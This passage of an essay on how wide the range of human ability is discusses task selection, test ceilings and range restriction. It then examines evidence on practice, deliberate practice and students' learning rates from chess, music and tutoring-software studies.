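Noise in the measurements can hide real differences between people, so low reliability doesn't prove that they are alike. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a flanker task redesigned so that people had to pay more attention to the conflicting information. This version picked up reliable differences between people in under 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues had used 720. Part of the apparent sameness therefore came from the design of the original task.

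### Problems at the limit of human ability

Most people could not have invented general relativity, but this doesn't show that the range of human intelligence is wide, because it would also be true if the range were very narrow. Physicists admire general relativity because almost nobody could have invented it, so the example was chosen because most people would fail at it.

If every adult in a town is between 170 and 171 centimetres tall, a bell can still hang so high that only the tallest can touch it. Most people there can't reach the bell, even though their heights differ by less than 1%. To learn about the range of heights, one would have to know how far above an average person's reach the bell hangs. Similarly, people disagree about how far general relativity is beyond an average person's ability.

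Fame also goes mostly to whoever finishes first, which hides the people close behind. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on general relativity in the summer of 1915, and both men were working on its equations in the same weeks that November. Hilbert was not an average person, so this doesn't show that the range of human intelligence is narrow. But a list of who made each great discovery would make the gap between first and second place look enormous even when it was small.

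The list of admired problems also changes as people get better at them. Reading and long division were once specialist skills, but schools now teach them to nearly everyone, so nobody cites them as examples of what ordinary people can't do. A fairer list would have to include problems chosen without first checking who could solve them.

Some skills never get onto such a list because nearly everyone has them. There are no exams for adults in recognising a cat, walking across a crowded room or following a conversation, although engineers took decades to reproduce these skills in machines. Alexander points out that the brain solves difficult equations in milliseconds whenever someone catches a ball, while most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. People treat the multiplication as the sign of intelligence, probably because that is where they differ. Leaving out the shared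 skills makes people look further apart than they would if the list covered everything brains do.

But the claim that nearly everyone can talk depends on a standard that counts a mumbled sentence and a great speech as the same success. If judges scored how persuasive people were, speech would show large differences too. Skills that nearly everyone has are therefore weak evidence for a narrow range of intelligence unless someone measures how well people perform them.

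### Pass marks and fair fights

A threshold can turn a small difference in ability into the difference between success and failure. Suppose two students take an exam of 100 questions with a pass mark of 50. One has a 55% chance of answering each question correctly and the other has a 45% chance. The first student's expected score is only about 1.2 times the second's, but the first passes about 87% of the time and the second about 18%. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 500, they pass about 99.9% and 0.1% of the time. An employer who knows only that the first passed and the second failed can't tell how close their scores were.

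Many real tasks are pass or fail even though no examiner sets a cutoff. Someone who can hold seven digits in memory can dial a seven-digit phone number after hearing it once, but someone who can hold only six can't. Similarly, one wrong step makes a proof invalid. The gap in results is real and may matter a great deal, but it is a poor measure of the gap in the underlying ability.

Another kind of selection affects contests between people and machines. Alexander had wondered why a computer that examines millions of moves and a person with good intuition are so often about equally good. A Slate Star Codex reader, alexsloat, replied that people compare the two only when both have a chance. Nobody organises a match at compiling spreadsheets, because the computer would always win, or at charming voters, because the person would.

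Organisers can also adjust the conditions to make a match closer. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who gave it a head start of eleven stones. If people mainly see machines in contests arranged this way, machines will often seem to fall between weak and strong humans, and the human range will look large. This can't fully explain why the range looks large in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of weak players to that of the best.

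### Ceilings and screened groups

Most of the effects described so far exaggerate the differences between people, but easy tasks can hide them. If Anna and Ben take a test with 100 questions of difficulty −5, both will probably get 98 or more right. A reader of the scores would conclude that they are equally able, although Anna's odds of answering each question correctly are 7.4 times Ben's.

The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults on reading, arithmetic and problem solving, using situations from work, home and public life. In one of the easier reading questions, people read a text message from a bank and say how long a code is valid. In one of the harder ones, they compare an article about exercising at a desk with a blog on the same subject and find a statement that two particular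 people would both accept.

The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* uses one 500-point scale for both people's scores and the difficulty of questions. A person succeeds 67% of the time on questions whose difficulty equals their score. Someone who scores 300 in reading succeeds on 97% of questions at a difficulty of 200, 95% at 250, 67% at 300 and 28% at 350. If success depends only on the gap between score and difficulty, someone who scores 250 would succeed on 95% of questions at 200, 67% at 250 and 28% at 300. The better reader would then succeed 1.02 times as often at 200, 1.4 times as often at 250 and 2.4 times as often at 300.

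These figures roughly follow the pattern of Anna and Ben. Under the simple log-odds formula, each extra 50 points of difficulty should divide the odds of success by the same number. In the OECD's figures, the odds fall by a factor of 1.7 between 200 and 250 and by about 9 between 250 and 300. This is probably because some questions separate good and bad readers much more sharply than others.

The survey also has a ceiling. The OECD puts reading scores of 376 or more in "Level 5", but the 2023 test contained no reading questions at that level, because very long and complicated texts would have taken too much time. In the OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, one of the hardest reading questions has a difficulty of 372. An office worker who reads well and one of the best legal scholars in the world could both answer nearly every question correctly.

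Jobs can have ceilings too. A cashier can't serve more customers than come to the till, and an assembly-line worker can't go faster than the line, but a programmer has no such limit. This could partly explain why Hunter and colleagues found that output varied more in complex jobs than in simple ones. If so, workers in simple jobs may differ more in ability than their output shows.

Studying only people from a narrow range of ability, known as range restriction, also hides differences. If a university admitted everyone with an IQ above 115 and nobody else, the standard deviation of IQ among its students would be about 6.7 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

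Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, compared two lists of about 120,000 chess players each. The International Chess Federation's list at first included only players rated above 2200, and the federation lowered the limit in stages to about 1500 or below. The German federation's list includes all its members, even novices. The two sets of ratings barely overlapped, because only the best German players reached the level of the weakest players on the international list.

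The choice of list also affects how players seem to develop. On the international list, players first appear at around age ten with a rating of about 1900 and improve slowly until 39. On the German list, they start as novices, improve much faster and peak at the same age. The international list therefore leaves out most of the learning and everyone who gave up before becoming good. Vaci and colleagues argue that this may explain why researchers have disagreed about the age at which players peak and about differences between men and women. They add that researchers can't draw firm conclusions about talent from a list without the early years.

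*Playing off the curve* reports an average rating of 1387 and a standard deviation of 389 points for the German players. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a player who is better than 84% of the others is rated 778 points above one who is better than 16%, which gives the stronger player odds of about 88 to 1. Grace's estimate of a 300-point standard deviation gives odds of only 32 to 1 for the same comparison. Even the German list leaves out everyone who never joined a chess club.

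### Do whole fields escape the problem?

People who think the human range is wide can answer the objection about general relativity by looking at whole fields instead of single famous problems. In mathematical research, the least able people contribute nothing. The median person, they argue, contributes almost nothing, and the best researchers open up new branches. A whole field includes both easy and hard problems, so the examples haven't been chosen based on who fails them.

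The reply is partly right. Publication records cover ordinary papers as well as great ones, and they still show very large differences between researchers, even though universities have already screened out most people who would publish nothing. If the range of ability were narrow, luck, accumulated advantage or the multiplication of small differences would have to produce those gaps.

But research is an unusual field because journals publish only new results. Once a result becomes easy, it moves into textbooks and no longer counts as research, so the tasks stay near the limit of what people can do. Mathematics in a wider sense includes checking a bill, reading a timetable and working out how much paint to buy. The median adult can do a lot of that, and would be much further from the bottom and closer to the top if tasks like these were included.

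Chess doesn't have this problem, because the rules stay the same as players improve and the players themselves provide opponents at every level. The wide range of skill in chess therefore doesn't depend on anyone choosing hard positions.

However, chess is a selected example, because people stay interested in games that reveal differences in skill. Competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), so it has no world championship. The same selection probably applies to sports and academic subjects. The wide range of skill in chess shows that people can differ enormously at some tasks, but it can't show that chess is typical.

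The objection about task selection applies when people infer a wide range in intelligence from a wide range in research or chess, as they often do without noticing. It doesn't apply to claims about how much better the best mathematicians are at proving theorems, because proving theorems is then the right task to measure.

### Is any set of tasks neutral?

The log-odds scale removes one source of bias, the difficulty of the questions. Anna and Ben are two units apart whether the questions are easy or hard, provided that the test includes enough questions of suitable difficulty to measure them. This works only for tasks that rank people in roughly the same order, so test makers drop questions that don't fit the scale, which is another way of selecting tasks.

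Including every possible task to avoid choosing among them would erase the differences between people, at least for search problems, where the aim is to find the best option among many. One of the "no free lunch" theorems shows that every search method that never repeats a guess does equally well when averaged over all logically possible problems with equal weight. Over that set, a genius would do no better than a person guessing at random. The result is useless as a description of people, because most of those problems have no pattern and never come up in real life. But it does show that any set of tasks on which some people do better than others already reflects a judgment about which tasks matter.

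Even with an agreed list of tasks, the difference between people depends on how much each success is worth. Suppose Anna and Ben both do nine tasks of difficulty −5 for every task of difficulty +5. If every success is worth the same, Anna produces 1.02 times as much value as Ben. The ratio rises to 1.2 if a success on a hard task is worth 100 times as much as one on an easy task, and to 5.6 if it is worth 10,000 times as much. An office that processes forms is close to the first case, and a drug company looking for new medicines may be close to the last.

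For some purposes, differences between people don't matter. According to a summary published by ASCD (1973), Popham and T. R. Husek argued in 1969 that variability between people is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test, which checks whether people have met a fixed standard. For example, a driving examiner has no reason to make the test harder if every candidate can drive safely. Popham later argued in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* that the label describes how someone interprets a result, not the test itself. The same reading score can show that a person reads better than 60% of adults or that the person can follow the instructions on a medicine bottle.

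The two sides of the dispute about the human range also need different tasks. Grace needs tasks that measure performance from total failure to the human best, including skills that nearly everyone has, while Yudkowsky needs tasks that no human can do, arranged by difficulty. Test makers have had little reason to write tasks that no one can do, since a question that everybody fails doesn't help them compare people.

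## How much of a gap in skill comes from practice?

Even when people agree on which tasks to compare, a difference in scores can have several causes. A chess champion beats a novice partly because he has played since childhood. A gap that comes mostly from experience is weak evidence that their minds are very different.

### Learning quickly and knowing a lot

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler distinguishes "learning capacity" from "competence", which correspond to learning ability and current skill. He notes that people call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she can't do much yet, and call an expert intelligent because of what he can already do.

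Drexler imagines a drug that stops an expert from forming long-term memories. The expert could learn nothing more but could still solve hard problems, and we would still call him intelligent. In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler gives amnesia as a real cause of the same condition. Most people learn while they work, so they rarely notice that they use "intelligence" to mean both learning ability and current skill. Drexler's concern was AI, because a developer can switch off a system's learning and keep its skills.

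Matthew Barnett applied the distinction to the human range in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*. Grace had based her case for a wide range on performance in games such as chess and Go. Barnett accepts that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would beat him easily, but says that Carlsen has played for several hours a day since the age of five, while he has hardly played. He thinks it would be fairer to compare Carlsen with experts who have practised as much, and expects that gap to be much smaller. He also argues that people learn at similar speeds, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

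Barnett quotes a thought experiment by Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy. Four hundred years ago, about 15% of people in Western Europe could read, and a priest might have guessed that only 20% or 30% were capable of learning. He would have mistaken a gap in schooling for a gap in ability. Khan suspects that people now make the same mistake about calculus. The spread of literacy doesn't show that he is right about calculus, and people who can read still differ a lot in how well they read.

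This weakens the inference from a wide range in chess skill to a wide range in intelligence, but it doesn't refute Grace's claim about performance, since Carlsen would still win.

### A quick learner with little practice

An invented example shows how practice can hide a difference in learning ability. Suppose that a player's rating depends on the hours of practice $h$ and on the number of points $g$ that the player gains each time those hours grow tenfold:

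$$\text{rating} = g \times \log_{10} h$$

Mia learns quickly and gains 600 points per tenfold increase. Tom gains 500.

| | After 100 hours | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mia (600 points per tenfold increase) | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Tom (500 points per tenfold increase) | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If Mia has practised for 100 hours and Tom for 10,000, Tom leads by 800 points, which gives him expected odds of 100 to one. Mia would need only about 2,150 hours to reach his rating, but someone who saw only their games would think Tom had much more talent.

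It is harder to say how many of the 800 points come from practice, because the formula multiplies practice by learning ability. If Mia also practised for 10,000 hours, she would gain 1,200 points and lead Tom by 400. If Tom had practised for only 100 hours, he would have 1,000 fewer points and trail Mia by 200. So practice adds either 1,200 points or 1,000, and Tom's slower learning takes away either 400 or 200. Both calculations are correct, and in both, practice accounts for more than the whole of Tom's lead.

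### Cattell, Wechsler and the car trunk

The psychologist Raymond Cattell had made a similar distinction in the 1940s. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing shape in a pattern. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, which testers usually measure with vocabulary or general knowledge. In Cattell's theory, people build crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn. Scores on pattern puzzles usually start to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades.

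A pattern test of fluid intelligence doesn't measure learning ability directly. It measures how many puzzles someone solves on a particular day, and experience affects that score. James Flynn reported in 1987 that the average score of young Dutch men on a pattern test had risen by about 20 IQ points in thirty years. Genes can't change that fast, so something about their schooling or surroundings must have made them better at the puzzles.

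Wechsler blurred the distinction by treating "capacity" and ability as the same thing. Turkheimer, who drew the comparison with a car trunk, regards this as a turning point in the history of intelligence testing. He mostly agrees that an IQ score measures what a person can do at present, but he objects that the word "capacity" makes it tempting to read the score as a limit on what the person could ever do. To justify that reading, a tester would have to identify someone who does badly now and show that they could do much better. Turkheimer doesn't rule out such cases, but he is still looking for a good example.

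### Why nobody can see learning ability directly

Learning ability shows only in changes in performance. A rating of 1,200 could be Mia's after 100 hours of practice or Tom's after about 250. To tell who learns faster, an observer would have to know how much each had practised, or measure both before and after the same amount of practice.

Who counts as the better learner can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose two people take the same typing course, and one improves from 20 words a minute to 40 while the other improves from 60 to 90. The first doubled her speed, but the second gained more words a minute.

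Differences in learning speed can also come from earlier experience. Someone who has played a lot of draughts will probably learn chess faster than someone who has never played a board game, even if they are equally good at learning in general. Barnett gives the example of a student who joins a graduate mathematics course without the background for it. The student struggles while the others keep up, but might learn just as fast if he had taken the earlier courses.

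Researchers can use a vocabulary test instead of watching people learn if they assume that everyone has had similar chances to meet the words. Under that assumption, a person who knows more words has probably learned faster. When people's chances differ, the test partly measures opportunity, as the school test question about celery does.

### From seven digits to seventy-nine

The clearest evidence of what practice can do comes from digit span, on which untrained adults differ by a factor of only about 2.5. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described training Faloon to repeat longer strings of digits. His span rose from 7 digits to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice, an elevenfold increase. He improved gradually, reaching 38 digits after about six months and 70 a year later (Chase and Ericsson, 1979).

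Faloon was a keen runner and learned to turn groups of digits into running times, so he might remember 3492 as a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. The training had therefore improved his memory for digits but not his memory in general. Other experts seem to have similarly specific skills. In a later report, Chase and Ericsson note that people who are very good at mental arithmetic usually have digit spans two or three times as long as normal.

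At the end of the experiment, the ratio between Faloon's score and a classmate's would have been more than four times the ratio between the strongest and weakest untrained adults. Almost none of that gap had existed two years earlier.

The experiment doesn't show that everyone could do the same. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes Faloon as a typical Carnegie Mellon undergraduate, but the university is selective, and few people would keep up such dull practice for 230 hours. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average memories who were later trained to repeat 80 to 90 digits, so Faloon was not unique. But three people are too few to show how much longer a slow learner would need than a fast one.

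### How many hours make a chess master?

There is better evidence from chess. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked Argentine players how much they had practised over their lives. The masters had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach that level, nearly an eightfold range.

Under the formula used for Mia and Tom, this eightfold difference in hours corresponds to a much smaller difference in learning ability. If a master has a rating of 2,200, the fastest player gained about 632 points per tenfold increase in practice and the slowest about 503, a difference of 26%. If both had stopped at 10,000 hours, however, the formula would put them about 520 points apart, making the faster learner about a 20-to-one favorite in a game between them. The formula is invented, but on any curve where progress slows with practice,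 small differences in learning lead to large differences in hours.

The eightfold range is also uncertain. Players had to recall their practice over many years, and errors in recall would widen the range. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, suggest that some players spent long periods playing socially without trying to improve, which would inflate their hours. On the other hand, the range leaves out the slowest learners, who practised for years and never became masters.

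Gobet and Campitelli concluded that practice is necessary but not sufficient for becoming an expert, and that starting age also matters. In a later study, *The role of practice in chess*, they found that masters had started practising earlier than players one level below them. Children may learn chess more easily than adults, as they seem to with languages. But children who show promise may also be introduced to the game earlier.

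### What share of the differences does practice explain?

In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer studied violinists at a music academy. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the weakest for about 4,600. The researchers called this deliberate practice, meaning practice explicitly aimed at improving, and argued that differences in performance can "largely be accounted for" by differences in practice.

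Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to measure the correlation $r$ between hours of practice and performance. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in performance that hours can predict. After a later correction, that share was 14% overall, 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions such as programming and selling insurance.

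Ericsson and Harwell objected that many of these studies didn't measure deliberate practice. Some counted team training or hours spent in lectures, and the studies of students mostly compared course grades with study time and ignored earlier schooling. Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies that measured performance reliably and counted practice that people did alone or with an individual coach. In the 14 of the 157 original results that remained, practice explained 29% of the variance.

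They then corrected for measurement error. People remember their practice imperfectly, and this weakens the correlation. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx} \times r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the reported hours and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the performance measure. Ericsson and Harwell used 0.6 for the hours and 0.8 for performance, which raised the share to 61%. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, replied that Ericsson had previously given a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8 for lifetime practice. The table shows how much each choice matters, with a reliability of 0.8 for performance in both corrected columns.

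| Studies included | No correction | Reliability of hours: 0.8 | Reliability of hours: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macnamara and colleagues | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| Ericsson and Harwell | 29% | 46% | 61% |

The choice of studies doubles the share in every column, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as practice. Ericsson and Harwell were right to drop course grades, which are a poor measure of expertise. But Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson's criteria changed over the years. He had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had used as evidence for deliberate practice. Practice with a teacher, which Ericsson considered the best kind, did not predict performance significantly better than practice without one.

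Even if practice explains 61% of the variance in skill, large differences remain among people with equal practice. If practice explains a share $s$ of the variance, the standard deviation among people with the same hours is $\sqrt{1-s}$ times that of the whole group. In the German chess federation, the 84th and 16th percentiles are 778 points apart, which gives the stronger player odds of 88 to one. Among players with equal practice, the gap would be about 680 points and the odds about 50 to one if practice explained 23% of the variance, or about 490 points and 16 to one if it explained 61%. These figures are rough because the percentages come from many fields besides chess.

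### Why the share depends on the group

The percentages describe differences within the groups researchers studied, where nearly everyone had already practised a lot. They don't measure how much of the gap between a champion and a complete beginner comes from practice.

Suppose everyone follows the formula for Mia and Tom, and learning ability averages 550 rating points per tenfold increase in practice, with a standard deviation of 50. In a serious chess club, the middle two thirds of members might have practised for between 1,600 and 6,300 hours. Practice then explains about 47% of the variance in their ratings. In a group with many beginners, where the middle two thirds have practised for between 32 and 3,200 hours, it explains about 94%, even though learning ability varies by the same amount in both groups. If everybody had practised for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the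 differences, although nobody could play well without it.

Hambrick and colleagues report that practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among athletes who competed at national level or above, and range restriction probably accounts for part of this result too. Ericsson (2016) objected that the analysis left out two studies of top athletes in which individual training with a coach correlated with performance at 0.87 and 0.92, but two studies are not much evidence against the rest. Ericsson's view also doesn't fit a comparison that matched 83 medallists from the Olympics or world championships with 83 athletes who had not won medals there. By the age of 18, the medallists had trained for 948 fewer hours in their main sport, and they had started it about a year and a half later.

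### What the hours leave out

Some of the skill gap that hours of practice don't explain may still come from experience, because an hour of practice can improve skill a lot or hardly at all. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine who practised an instrument by playing a piece through a few times, without noticing their mistakes, and hardly improved. They also describe a study of expert pianists in which the older ones had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and the younger ones for 17,927, but the older pianists were no better. Most of their later practice had only maintained their existing skill.

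How much people practise may also depend on ability. The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that people give up activities they do badly, so those who practise most may be those who were good to begin with. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large twin study in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much people had practised music. Some of the 14% or 61% that practice explains could therefore reflect talent or interest.

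Mental ability also predicts performance among people with similar experience. Hambrick and colleagues describe data on 10,088 American military personnel in 31 jobs, who took a general ability test and were later assessed on practical tasks from their work. The correlation between test scores and performance on these tasks was 0.34 for people with one year of experience and 0.21 for those with two, and it stayed about the same after that. Practice reduced the advantage of people with higher test scores but did not remove it.

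## Do people learn at similar speeds?

People who have practised equally still differ greatly in skill, perhaps partly because they differ in learning ability. Barnett, however, thought that people differ little in how fast they learn. He pointed out that people read and listen to lectures at about the same pace, and that those who speed up remember less. In his essay, he claimed both that people with the same background and motivation learn a new task at roughly equal rates, and that most people could learn anything the best people can learn if they really tried.

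More than a year later, Barnett weakened the claim, writing that learning rates are highly unequal, but much less unequal than people's performance on tasks they have already learned. One reader guessed the opposite, suggesting that expert plumbers are all about equally good and that bright plumbers differ from dull ones in how quickly they become experts. Barnett replied that plumbing may have a low skill ceiling, but that chess and Go don't.

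Both could be right about their own examples. If there is only so much to learn in a job, slow learners eventually catch up, but nobody learns all of chess, so a faster learner can stay ahead for life. The military data look like a mixture, since the advantage of people with high test scores shrank but didn't disappear.

The claim also depends on who is included. Another reader objected that Barnett couldn't have spent much time with people who struggle to read, add or remember yesterday's lesson. Barnett then suggested comparing only people with a college education who can concentrate on hard intellectual work. This range restriction again makes the claim easier to defend.

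### A starting point and a slope

Teaching software records every answer, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories of how much they practised. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, used 27 sets of these records, with 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners. The courses covered mathematics, science and languages, from the last years of primary school to college. The researchers had hoped to find the fast learners and work out what made them fast.

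They first divided each course into small skills. For example, working out 2 × 8 − 30 requires multiplication and a subtraction that gives a negative number. Working out 30 − 2 × 8 requires multiplication, subtraction and knowing the order of operations, because someone who goes from left to right gets it wrong. The researchers compared different ways of dividing up each course and kept the one that best predicted students' answers.

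Each new question on a skill counts as one attempt. The student succeeds only by answering correctly the first time, without a hint. After a mistake, the software gives feedback and help, and the student usually has to enter or look at a correct answer before moving on.

Suppose that student $i$ has already made $T$ attempts at skill $k$. The model for the probability $p$ of success on the next one is

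$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T$$

The first bracket is the starting point, the sum of the average starting knowledge $\theta$, how far this student is above or below it ($\theta_i$), and how easy the skill is ($\beta_k$). The second bracket is the learning rate, or the gain in log-odds per attempt. It is the sum of the average rate $\delta$, this student's difference from it ($\delta_i$), and the skill's difference from it ($\gamma_k$). If people learn at similar speeds, every $\delta_i$ should be close to zero.

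The typical student began with 65% of answers correct, even though a lecture or some reading usually came before the practice. Each attempt added about 0.09 log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points. Students needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, which the researchers treated as mastery. This table shows how much the number of attempts varied:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
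| Correct answers at the start | 55% | 66% | 75% |
| Attempts needed to reach 80%, for students ranked by starting knowledge | 13.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Attempts needed to reach 80%, for students ranked by learning rate | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The second row is calculated as if everyone learned at the average rate, and the third as if everyone started from the average point. A student with little starting knowledge needs about nine more attempts than one with a lot, while a slow learner needs only one more than a fast learner.

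Suppose Ruth starts at 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which means she answers 55% of questions correctly, and Omar starts at 1.0, or 73%. Both gain 0.1 per attempt. Omar reaches 80%, which is 1.39 on this scale, after 4 attempts. Ruth reaches it after 12, by which time Omar answers 90% correctly. A teacher who tested them only then might think Omar had learned faster, but he learned at the same rate and started ahead.

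The two students learn equally fast only on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, Ruth gains 2.5 from her first attempt and Omar 1.9, so she looks like the faster learner. The researchers had good reason to use log-odds, because someone who already gets most answers right has few percentage points left to gain. On the log-odds scale, each attempt cuts the odds of a mistake by about 10% for both students.

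A model could also miss real differences, so Koedinger and colleagues tested it on simulated students who learned at very different rates, and it detected the differences. In the real data, it also found large differences between skills. The middle half of skills covered a range of learning rates seven times as wide as the middle half of students did. Students did differ a little, and giving each student their own learning rate improved the model in 15 of the 27 data sets, even by the stricter of two tests that penalise added complexity.

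Learning rates varied more in languages than in mathematics or science. The researchers suggest that a student can often work out a mathematical rule in several ways, so someone who lacks one piece of background knowledge can use another. Students can't work out that English speakers say "the" before the names of oceans but not lakes. They have to memorise facts like this, so differences in memory may matter more in languages.

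Chemistry shows a similar pattern. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* covers more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course at American two-year colleges. Students who were less prepared in mathematics started further behind on math-heavy topics but learned them at nearly the same rate as everyone else.

### How small is a small difference?

The standard deviation of starting knowledge was 0.65 log-odds, and the standard deviation of learning rates was 0.015 log-odds *per attempt*. Because the units differ, the sizes of these figures alone don't establish that starting knowledge matters more than learning rate. Which matters more depends on how many attempts people make.

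After seven attempts, differences in learning rate produce a standard deviation of only about 0.1 log-odds. After 43 attempts they would produce 0.65, as much as the differences in starting knowledge. Progress on a single skill normally slows down long before then, so the calculation can't predict what happens over years of study. But it shows that a small difference in rate that is unimportant in one unit of a course can become important over a long education.

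Learning rates can also be compared with Wechsler's ratios, because a gain per attempt has a true zero. The standard deviation of 0.015 is 17% of the typical rate of 0.09. If learning rates are lognormal and a thousand people are ranked from slowest to fastest, the 999th learns about 2.6 times as fast as the 2nd, which is close to Wechsler's ratio of 2.5 for card sorting. So students whose learning rates look "astonishingly similar" may differ about as much as people do in many simple abilities.

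Justin Skycak, who taught calculus to schoolchildren in an accelerated programme in Pasadena, also thinks the word "similar" is too strong. In *Critique of Paper*, he notes that students at the upper quartile of learning rate gained about 1.5 times as many percentage points per attempt as those at the lower quartile. He puts the ratio at two on the log-odds scale, which seems too high. The learning rates of the middle half of students spanned only 0.018 log-odds around a typical rate of 0.09, which implies a ratio of about 1.2. His stronger point is that the upper quartile is far below the people anyone would call brilliant at mathematics.

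### Fitting the model again

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) repeated the analysis on new data in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. They work for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program for schools. They used records from over 15,000 students on six topics, mostly about areas and circles, from the 2022–23 school year.

The students again differed much more in starting knowledge than in learning rate. The gap in learning rate between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about 4% to 26% of the average rate, depending on the topic, compared with about 20% in the original study. Simpson and colleagues also reproduced the original figures for five of the 27 data sets almost exactly, and found that changing how they divided a course into skills made little difference.

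They were more cautious about the model, which is very new and gave surprisingly uncertain estimates of the average starting point, for reasons they could not fully explain. The replication also shares any weakness in the original method, because it used the same model on the same kind of data.

The model fits a straight line to each student's progress, which may be a weakness because real progress is usually fast at first and then levels off. Suppose a fast learner goes from 0.2 to 2.2 on the log-odds scale (from 55% to 90%) in 10 attempts and a slow learner takes 30. Both stay at that level until they have made 100 attempts. Over the first 10 attempts, the fast learner gains 0.2 per attempt and the slow one about 0.07. Averaged over all 100, both gain 0.02, so the threefold difference disappears.

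In many of the data sets, a few very long runs of practice make up most of the records. In an online statistics course, a student typically made three attempts at a skill, but some made as many as 99. The 14% of runs that were longer than ten attempts contained 77% of the answers. The length of a run isn't random, since some programs stop giving students questions on a skill once they have mastered it.

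In 2026, researchers tested how much this matters by refitting the model to 26 of the data sets. They first got almost the same results as the original study. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible in 20 data sets, the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread of starting knowledge barely changed.

They also analysed short and long runs of practice separately in the nine data sets that allowed it. In all nine, the estimated spread of learning rates was larger for the short runs, usually by a factor of three or more. In one geometry course it was 0.103 for short runs and 0.014 for long ones. The spread of starting knowledge was again about the same for both.

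The measured spread in learning rates also depends on the summary used. When a student has made few attempts, the model estimates a learning rate close to the average, because a few answers are weak evidence that the student is unusual. This pulls the students' estimated rates closer together. The model separately estimates the spread in the whole population, which avoids this problem. The median of that estimate was 0.025, compared with 0.015 for the spread of the students' individual estimates.

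The table converts these figures into Wechsler's ratio, again assuming that learning rates are lognormal. The figures are rough because they combine medians from slightly different sets of courses.

| How the spread is estimated | Standard deviation, as a share of the average rate | 999th person in a thousand ÷ 2nd |
|---|---|---|
| Students' individual estimates, all attempts | 17% | 2.6 |
| Spread in the population, all attempts | 28% | 5 |
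| Spread in the population, first ten attempts | 43% | 11 |

The highest figure may not be right, because cutting off the data after ten attempts leaves less information about each student. The researchers who did this don't claim to have found the true spread, but their results show that the data are consistent with much larger differences than the original estimate suggested. With the spread from the first ten attempts, differences in learning rate would matter as much as differences in starting knowledge after about 12 attempts, instead of 43.

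### What the lesson had already taught

Skycak's main objection is that the model starts counting at the first practice question, when students have usually already had a lesson or done some reading. The objection would apply even if everyone improved by the same amount per attempt.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are both new to a topic, and Omar understands most of the explanation in the lesson while Ruth understands about half. Omar learns faster, but the model would give them the same learning rate and treat the whole difference as starting knowledge. Skycak uses the study's quartiles to show that a student who needs far fewer questions can get a slightly lower learning rate. A student who starts at 75% needs 3 or 4 questions to reach mastery and gets a rate of about 0.08, while one who starts at 55% needs 13 and gets about 0.09.

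Koedinger and colleagues think differences in starting knowledge probably come from earlier practice. For example, a child may have talked about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. At 0.09 log-odds per attempt, about ten earlier attempts at each skill would produce the gap between the two quartiles. In a course with 50 skills, that would be about 500 questions, which is plausible for a child who gets a lot of help at home. It is less plausible for a topic that students rarely meet outside class, such as drawing force vectors in physics.

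They also describe a computer simulation of a learner that can reproduce the differences in starting knowledge with a single number for each student's earlier practice. This shows that earlier practice could explain the differences, but not that it does. They suggest testing this directly by counting how much students practise before a course begins and seeing whether that accounts for their different starting points. The test would be difficult, and until someone does it, the data fit both explanations.

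Skycak's own evidence comes from teaching. He compares a class of five students with a boy he calls M, whom he taught for an hour each weekend. Both prepared for the same calculus exam, which has a top mark of 5. The class worked for an hour every school day, answered roughly 4,000 questions and scored an average of 3.6. M answered about 400 calculus questions in a year and scored 5. Skycak says M understood far more from a first explanation and remembered it for longer.

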